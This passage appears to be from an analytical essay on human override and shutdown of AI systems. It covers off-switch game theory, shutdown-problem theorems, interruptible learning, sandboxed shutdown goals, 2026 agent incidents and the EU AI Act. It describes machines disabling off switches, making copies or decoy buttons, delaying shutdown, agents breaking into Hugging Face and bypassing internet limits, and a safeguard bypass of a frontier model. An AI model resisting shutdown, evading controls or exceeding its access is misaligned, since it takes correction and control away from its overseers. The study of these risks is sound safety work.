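A risk score cannot stop a judge from rejecting it, but a more capable machine might be able to disable its own off switch. It could have a reason to do so even without a survival instinct. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off on the way, so it does better if the switch doesn't work.

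In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small mathematical game to work out when a machine would do better not to disable its off switch. They found that the machine must be uncertain about what the person wants and must treat the person's use of the switch as evidence about that. Saying that a machine "wants" or "prefers" something need only mean that it acts as if it did, as Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem*.

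### Act, wait or switch off

The machine moves first. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how good or bad the action would be. Switching off has a value of zero.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

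Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε. She allows a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 20 × ε = 7 − 13ε

This is more than 1 when ε is below about 0.46. The machine should wait even for someone who is wrong four times in ten, because acting on its own guess is barely better than doing nothing.

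If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5ε. Waiting is now better only if the person is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

| | Action good with probability 0.7 | Action good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Waiting, person never wrong | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Waiting, person wrong 5% of the time | 6.4 | 9.0 |
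| Waiting, person wrong 20% of the time | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Waiting, person wrong 50% of the time | 0.5 | 4.3 |

This is the earlier cost test, with h = 1 − ε and f = ε, but now the machine applies it to the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, whatever the machine believes about the action. Its advantage over the next best option is the expected benefit from good outcomes or the expected harm from bad ones, whichever is smaller. In the example, these are 7 and 6, so waiting gains 6. If the probability of a good outcome rises to 0.95, they become 9.5 and 1, so waiting gains only 1. A machine that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting.

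For waiting to be worthwhile, the person's choice must also depend on whether the action is good. Someone who decides by tossing a coin is wrong half the time, and waiting for her decision is worse than acting at once in both columns of the table. Likewise, the machine learns nothing about the action's value from a lightning strike that cuts its power.

### A machine that rates its supervisor

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. The model correctly implies that the car should not defer to the toddler, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

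For less extreme cases, the model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one illustrative setting, a person would wrongly stop the +10 action 27% of the time but allow the −20 action only 12% of the time, so waiting for her decision would be worth about 4.4. The Ohio State experiment gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because its participants followed misleading predictions about patients heading for an emergency. If a person approves everything the machine proposes, the off switch provides no protection, and waiting is worth exactly as much as acting at once.

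A more basic difficulty is that the machine has to estimate ε. People readily agree about the toddler, but the same calculation applies to any adult the machine rates as unreliable. A machine that applied it to the results from the mid-Atlantic bail courts would have grounds to bypass most of the judges. Some people would accept that for bail, where the evidence against the judges' overrides is fairly good. But a person's authority to override the machine would then depend on the machine's estimate of that person's reliability, and that estimate may be one of the things that has gone wrong.

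### Confident and mistaken

Suppose the machine estimates the chance of a good outcome at 0.95 when it is really 0.7, and the person is wrong 20% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 7.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 1 and waiting 4.4, so the machine's overestimate has made it stop deferring to the person who was there to correct that error.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error could do this. In his example, there is a 10% chance that the machine's formula for the person's wishes has a plus sign where it should have a minus. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, the machine calculates a gain of 54 from an action that would make the person lose 50. It proceeds whatever she says, because its formula favours the action under every possibility it considers. Averaged over all cases, this is a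 loss of 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever she does.

Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The person can ask for a safe action worth 1 and order a shutdown if the machine does something else. This strategy gives an average of 0.9. But if a route exists on which nobody can give the shutdown command, the faulty machine takes it, and the average is again a loss.

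More uncertainty would help, but Carey argues that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which is too much to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that the person is the machine's only source of information in their game. If it could learn about her wishes in another way, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Carey concludes that their theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

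### Why a useful machine may care about the button

Thornley asks whether designers could build a capable machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise pursues its goals well. He proves three theorems that suggest this is difficult.

In his basic set-up, the machine can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down. This follows from conditions that seem modest, such as consistent preferences and the ability to think one step ahead. A condition more open to dispute is that the machine has no preference against interfering with the button in itself.

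A designer might therefore want a machine that has no preference about the button. Thornley's example of a fact-finding machine shows why that is hard to combine with usefulness. The machine's run is short if someone presses the button and long if no one does, and in either case it can find between zero and five facts. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, which gives it a reason to prevent the press. If it can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible comparisons between a short run and a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to either cause or prevent the press.

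Patience makes the problem worse. Suppose the machine would give up 50 facts now to find 101 in the next period. Thornley shows that it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. Designers could make it less patient, but it would then be worse at any task whose benefits come later.

Designers could also train the machine to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result, because the machine might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference covered in training. It could still mislead the people in charge, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one.

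Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that Thornley's argument leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and a machine designed to respect people's wishes would also have a direct reason to comply.

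This is a fair criticism of how much the theorems prove, but it raises the same problem as the off-switch game, because a request changes the machine's behaviour only if the machine interprets it correctly and gives it enough weight, which Carey's faulty machine did not. Thorstad mainly argues against the stronger claim that machines would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and he is right that this claim needs further assumptions. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in contrived tests, but Thorstad considers this weak evidence about what they would do in a catastrophe.

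Thornley favours dropping the condition that the machine can rank every pair of outcomes. The machine would still prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained software agents to behave this way in small grid puzzles. The agents learned to choose the length of a run almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as that length allowed.

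Thorstad objects that such an agent still chooses at random when the longer run offers vastly more coins. A machine that people use for long projects would often stop early for no good reason. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game, treating shutdown as a special case of a machine helping someone whose wishes it does not fully know.

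### Learning from interruptions

A machine can also learn to avoid interruptions without understanding what an off switch is. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, using numerical rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a worker shuts it down and carries it inside. If an interrupted trip earns nothing, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes.

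Orseau and Armstrong want such a robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, one method, estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. If the best next action is worth 1, but half the time an operator forces the robot to take one worth 0, Q-learning still counts the next step as 1. Sarsa counts it as 0.5 on average, so the interruptions make that path look worse. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

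The proof depends on two conditions that would matter in practice. The first is that the operator overrides the robot's choice of action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for such algorithms, contrasts this with holding the robot in place, which counts as part of the robot's surroundings. The second is that the stop must sometimes fail during training, which is awkward for an emergency stop. If it always worked in certain situations, the robot might never explore what lies beyond them, so the proof assumes that a press of the button takes effect with a probability that only gradually approaches one.

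Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the right rewards. Their method prevents interruptions from distorting what the robot learns, but a robot with the wrong goal would go back to pursuing it after every interruption.

### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines the opposite approach of giving an AI system shutdown as its primary goal, which others had suggested before. Such a system might switch itself off immediately and do no work. Carey had found this problem with a machine that earned a large reward for shutting down, which it did even when it was working properly.

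Conitzer's answer is to make shutdown difficult to reach. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and the shutdown button is between them. A system that cannot escape the inner sandbox pursues its secondary goal of being helpful, while one with dangerous abilities gets out and presses the button. For example, developers could set up a public website that triggers a shutdown when the system visits it. If the system gained unrestricted access to the internet, visiting that site would be the quickest way to achieve its main goal of being shut down.

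An ordinary tripwire has to catch a system that may be trying to avoid it, whereas this one gives the system a reason to set it off. Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using it would never create a dangerous system, but the proof needs four assumptions:

- for every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is enough to escape the inner sandbox
- developers test a system with abilities between those two levels before they build anything stronger
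- that system escapes and presses the button immediately
- developers then stop building stronger systems

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and describes how each could fail. Developers would have to foresee every dangerous ability to provide a way out for it, which is a serious weakness in a safety valve because its main purpose is to guard against unforeseen dangers. A sudden jump in ability could skip the intermediate level. The system might delay its shutdown to finish other work or to make sure the shutdown will succeed, perhaps by creating more AI systems to help. It might also shut itself down in a destructive way.

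The last assumption depends on people who would have a strong reason to carry on. After a shutdown, a company could decide that it had made the inner sandbox too weak, strengthen it and restart the system. Repeating this would gradually remove the protection. If the system instead worked well for years and people came to depend on it, a new discovery might enable it to shut itself down when they could not manage without it.

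Conitzer presents the idea as one tool among others and suggests adding it to systems that developers have already tried to make safe. That seems a reasonable use, but even as a backup, the idea relies on the system pursuing the goal its developers intended.

### A stop that does not need the machine's consent

In all these designs, the stop works only if the machine has the right beliefs, rewards or goals, but people are most likely to need it when one of those is wrong. A stop should therefore not depend on the machine's consent. Carey suggests relying on much less, such as one small module that engineers have verified, similar to the simple monitor Hobbs and colleagues recommend for aircraft.

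His example also shows that a hard-coded stop fails if the machine can avoid it, so the means of stopping should be out of the machine's reach, as when someone outside the model cuts its power or network access. Stopping one program may not be enough either. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats a machine's decision to obey as separate from the shutdown itself, and counts the machine as off only if any other agents it has created are off too. A switch the machine can't reach still leaves open Perez's questions about who may use it and on what evidence.

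Training a machine to defer is still worthwhile, because a machine that tends to defer has less reason to evade an external stop. But the stop has to work even when that training fails.

Such a stop also works for a person who is wrong to use it, including the toddler in the car. The off-switch game handles this by letting the machine ignore people it rates as unreliable. Designers can instead decide in advance who has access to the switch, for example by putting it where an adult can reach it but the toddler can't.

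## Stopping AI agents and frontier models in 2026

Software developers already work with AI agents that they can stop at any moment. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads files, writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer. The developer can refuse a command before the agent runs it, interrupt the agent while it works, or reject the result. Data from 2026 suggest that refusing commands one at a time gives developers very little protection.

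### Approving, watching and interrupting

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's engineers call the result "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

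To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so h in the earlier formula fell by two thirds within a single session.

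The results also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check. Of the 116 commands it missed, testers refused six, or 5%, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, as Radpour's multiplication assumes, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same test, which is needed to estimate f. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different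 work.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. OpenAI had released a similar option in April, in which a separate agent approves or denies risky actions in place of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Both arrangements resemble the monitor that Hobbs and colleagues recommend placing over a complicated controller, except that here the monitor is itself an AI system that engineers can't fully verify. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

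Many users had already given up their veto over an agent's actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

People examine plans much more critically, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes the whole task, so it may be easier to judge than a single command late in a long series. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers begin overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning the work, well before there is any code to check.

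As developers gain experience with AI agents, they approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns over the same range. Experienced users seem to be replacing the veto with something closer to an emergency stop. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt.

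Independent data show people stepping in about as often. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote some of it. But code written entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent shared the writing and 0.12 when people worked alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent objections evidently did not prevent those flaws.

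What people check seems to matter more than how often they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent on tasks that contained a hidden defect. One task required them to notice that the refund logic was wrong, correct it and test the new version. Some participants failed even after seeing evidence that revealed the defect. Participants did better in a second round without checking more often, because they targeted their checks better and understood the results better.

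Time pressure discourages careful checking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Several said they skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long. Adding more explanation therefore has limited benefit, as the Ohio State experiment also found with its annotations.

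### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer's interruption stops one agent on one task, but in June 2026 the US government caused two frontier models, among the most capable of their time, to become unavailable to all their users.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

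Anthropic received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do so. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

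The government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of those powers for this purpose. The government has never published the order, and Perez notes that its exact legal basis is unknown.

The evidence behind the order was also mostly hidden at first. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

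Anthropic replied that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back, and the government has disclosed no specific finding of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether the override was rightful.

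The harm from the stop is easier to see. Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026). An article by UK lawyers on Mondaq noted that British customers lost both models without warning. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find weaknesses before attackers did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the loss of a leading model already in users' hands "unprecedented and deeply jarring". Anthropic's other models stayed available, which must have reduced the disruption for customers who could switch.

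On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" but kept Fable 5 barred (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which means both h and f in the earlier formula went up.

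Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company doesn't describe these promises as formal conditions of the models' return. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

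The episode shows that people can stop a frontier model within hours if it runs on servers that one company controls. Anthropic could not stop the model selectively because it had no way to check users' nationality. Such a check would have made the stop narrower, but users would have lost some privacy. Acting before release would also have been less disruptive. The same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request and under protest, according to Perez, and nobody lost a tool they already depended on.

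### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Anthropic knew which models it had to switch off. A month later, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had to stop agents whose owner it could not identify.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure earlier that week and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to other services). The company's security team had detected and stopped the agents, largely with its own AI tools. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company did not yet know which model the attack used.

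OpenAI found out four days later that the agents were its own. They had been running with reduced safeguards in an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. According to Perez, a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. On that timeline, Hugging Face noticed and ended the intrusion within days, while OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until about a week after it ended. Hugging Face had the evidence and could lock the agents out of its own systems, but it couldn't shut them down or stop them from going elsewhere. OpenAI had the authority and the means to shut them down but had not yet connected them with the attack. Similarly, the engineer in Jakarta could have grounded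 the Lion Air aircraft but did not know what the previous crew had seen.

Hugging Face was well placed to notice the attack because it had a security team and AI tools watching its systems. A small business or a local hospital may not have these, so Hugging Face's success is weak evidence that the next victim would stop a similar attack as quickly.

The safeguards on commercial models also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, but their guardrails blocked work on malicious software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It turned to the Chinese model GLM instead. A classifier that refuses such a request makes a wrongful override, in this case during an emergency. Developers who widen the safety margin of these classifiers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, have to consider that they may hinder emergency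 responses as well as irritate programmers whose harmless requests get blocked.

### OpenAI pauses its own work

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause, since ended, in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

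A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and no restart appears to have been reported by early October.

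These pauses differ from the Fable withdrawal mainly in who bears the losses. Few people outside OpenAI depend on a model that is still in training, so the company can justify a pause on weaker evidence than a recall would need. OpenAI alone also decides when the evidence is good enough to resume, and it loses money while it waits. The government had the opposite incentive in June, because it could keep Fable 5 offline without losing revenue.

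OpenAI also has a rule for faster stops. According to Gulf News, when its monitoring raises the most severe type of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The rule sensibly makes pausing the default, but agents can do a lot in half an hour. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 in that time, and 700 agents would take 126,000. The rule also doesn't help if the monitoring fails to raise an alert.

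### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Two stops in one summer are too few to show whether people usually manage to halt AI systems that cause harm. Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used a copy from May 2026, before either stop.

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently review 1,400 incidents. Each model recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and what could have stopped it. He resolved their disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance and decided some of the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

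In 972 of these (80%), nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic stop built into the system | 32 |

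Perez then asked what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not, like the passers-by at the Davis station escalator. He judged that a stop was possible in principle in all of the remaining 632 but unavailable in practice, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology was missing in 126.

The missing element depended heavily on the harm and on how independently the system acted:

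| Incidents in which a stop was possible but unavailable | Number | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Harm to society | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Harm from false or abusive information | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| System that only produces an output | 538 | 87% | 13% |
| System that assists a person's decision | 59 | 58% | 42% |
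| System that acts on its own over many steps | 35 | 14% | 86% |

A company can take down a biased scoring program in minutes if someone has the power to make it, but a court order can't help a pedestrian when a car's sensors have failed to recognise her.

The figures for information depend on a debatable choice. Perez counted deepfakes and other fabricated content on online platforms as lacking legal authority, because no law required anyone to remove them. He acknowledges that platforms also can't reliably screen out such content in advance, so someone else might count many of these cases as lacking technology. He doesn't report how often the two models agreed on this distinction.

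Some of the other categories are also hard to apply. Perez counts the COMPAS risk score, which US courts use in bail and sentencing, as a case of missing authority. But Wisconsin's highest court considered the score and allowed judges to keep using it, so arguably an authority existed and chose not to stop it. He counts Uber's suspension of road tests after the Tempe crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots within days after one hit a child. These difficulties showed in the two models' answers, which matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases where the answers matched, he changed the answer in five.

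The 80% is also a share of reported failures, so it doesn't measure the chance that a dangerous system will keep running. If somebody stops a system before it does harm, the incident may never reach the database, just as a crew's successful recovery from a fault may never reach an accident file. The catalogue also contains far more deepfakes and false claims than physical accidents, and half of its incidents date from 2024 or later.

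Perez found that stops became more common as systems became more independent. Of the systems that only produced an output, 18% were stopped, compared with 23% of those that assisted a person and 32% of those that acted on their own. The last figure gives little reason for optimism about AI agents, because most of the systems in that group were not agents of the kind that broke into Hugging Face. Of the 30 that lacked the technology for a stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The study is much better evidence about biased scores and deepfakes than about coding agents.

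### What keeps going after a stop

Stopping the program that runs an agent may leave much of its work running. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Shutting down the agent afterwards doesn't cancel the instruction. Somebody has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete and whether the bank can still reverse it. Similarly, if an agent has changed a thousand customer records, somebody has to check them all.

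Agents also consist of several parts, often run by different organisations. The program on a company's computer sends the current state of the task to a model in a data centre, receives the next step and carries it out. It may start other programs, schedule tasks for later or pass work to other agents. Each way of stopping it reaches only some of these:

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
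|---|---|---|
| Closing the agent's program | That agent's next steps | Other agents, and programs it has already started |
| Cutting its link to the model | New decisions that depend on that link | Scheduled tasks, and agents using another copy of the model |
| Cutting its network access | New contact with outside systems | Work on the same computer, and instructions already sent |
| Cancelling its passwords and keys | New use of those accounts | Payments and orders already made through them |

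In advice published on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also said that ending an agent's own process may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, Gulf News reports. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly, keep logs and trace each action to a particular system or user. The advice is interim and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

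Traceable actions would have helped at Hugging Face, since the victim might then have known whom to call. They also let staff undo what an agent has done, because without a log staff can't tell the agent's changes from everyone else's.

A single organisation may not be able to use every control in the table. A business can shut down its own agent but does not control the data centre. The model's developer can cut off an account but may not know what the agent has left unfinished. Perez describes agents as systems that many parties can partly stop but nobody can stop completely. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, people can keep running copies that the developer cannot switch off.

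A complete stop can also come at a bad moment, as it did when the Ethiopian Airlines crew disconnected the electric trim with the stabiliser already in a dangerous position. An agent stopped while moving records between two databases might have deleted them from one before writing them to the other. The chemical plant's ordered shutdown is a better model for such a task than the escalator's button. Designers could have the agent work in small steps that it either completes or reverses, so a stop never leaves more than one step unfinished.

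Some results can't be reversed. Perez imagines an agent that sells an investor's shares faster than the investor can read the confirmations. In another scenario, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. People could halt that agent in a second, but the plants would take days to recover. A veto or narrow permissions protect people from such actions better than any stop. For example, an agent that is allowed to review invoices but not pay them can't make a payment that someone later needs to reverse.

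### Working without the AI

The water supply in Perez's scenario fails because the country has no other source. On a smaller scale, a business may hesitate to stop a misbehaving agent because it has no other way to get the work done, and it may lose an agent that is working properly when somebody else orders a stop. Lawyers writing on Mondaq imagine an accountancy firm whose agent takes on every new client, from the compliance checks to the contract. The firm could manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks would be disastrous.

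Contracts give customers little protection against losing access to a model. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the customer's losses. Keeping the model on servers in Britain would not prevent this, since a supplier abroad can still switch it off. The lawyers suggest preparing to move to another provider, older software or manual work, and testing those plans. Switching providers is the easiest option when one company withdraws one model, as in June 2026, but it may fail if a government order or technical fault affects several providers at once.

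A proposal for chemical plants goes further and raises the question of whether a plant could run without its AI for 72 hours, starting this week. Most plants that use AI use it to advise operators on settings or to sort alarms. Separate safety equipment shuts down a unit without the AI when pressure or temperature passes a limit. The greater concern in the proposal is that operators who have followed the software's suggestions for years may no longer know the normal settings or how one unit affects the next.

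Under the proposal, a plant would write down the triggers for switching the AI off or limiting it to giving advice, such as corrupted sensor data, settings that start to swing back and forth, or an operator's sense that the advice doesn't fit what the plant is doing. Console operators could act on these triggers without waiting for an AI specialist, and cybersecurity staff could not veto an urgent safety decision. The plant would also set a target, such as having the unit stable under manual control within 30 minutes, and measure whether its staff could meet it.

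To show what a drill might reveal, the proposal describes an imaginary distillation column that has run with AI for three years. The staff expect to stabilise it within 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes them much longer. One junior operator has never run the column without the software and has only seen it done on training slides. The example isn't evidence of how real plants would perform, but it applies Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to a new kind of automation. A plant could test the argument cheaply on a simulator before trying a drill on a working unit.

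The drill would also cover the restart. Staff would first find the cause of the fault and check the AI's data. They would then restart the AI in an advisory role only. Operators would keep running the unit by hand and compare the AI's suggestions with their own decisions before giving it back any control.

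## Laws that require an override or a stop button

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some AI systems to have ways for people to override and stop them. Article 14 covers what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rates borrowers, supports police work or helps run electricity and water supplies. It also covers AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

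Companies don't have to comply yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

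### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, a high-risk system must come in a form that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

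How far each of these goes depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where people use it. The list allows for a veto, a correction, a takeover and an emergency stop. Its first three items are there because an override is of little use to someone who can't tell when the machine is wrong.

The Volvo experiments suggest, however, that being aware of automation bias protects only weakly against it. The Act requires effective oversight, but Article 14 sets no test of effectiveness, such as a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could meet every item on the list and still, like Boeing with MCAS, never measure how people respond.

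In remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed to a list of wanted people, at least two competent people must also verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. As with Radpour's researcher and AI assistant, the second check adds little if both checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Working separately makes shared mistakes less likely, but can't rule them out when both people are looking at the same blurred picture.

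EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person check on the grounds that it is disproportionate. This exemption could remove much of the protection, because these authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use the technology and a false match can lead them to arrest or turn away the wrong person.

### Who builds the controls and who uses them

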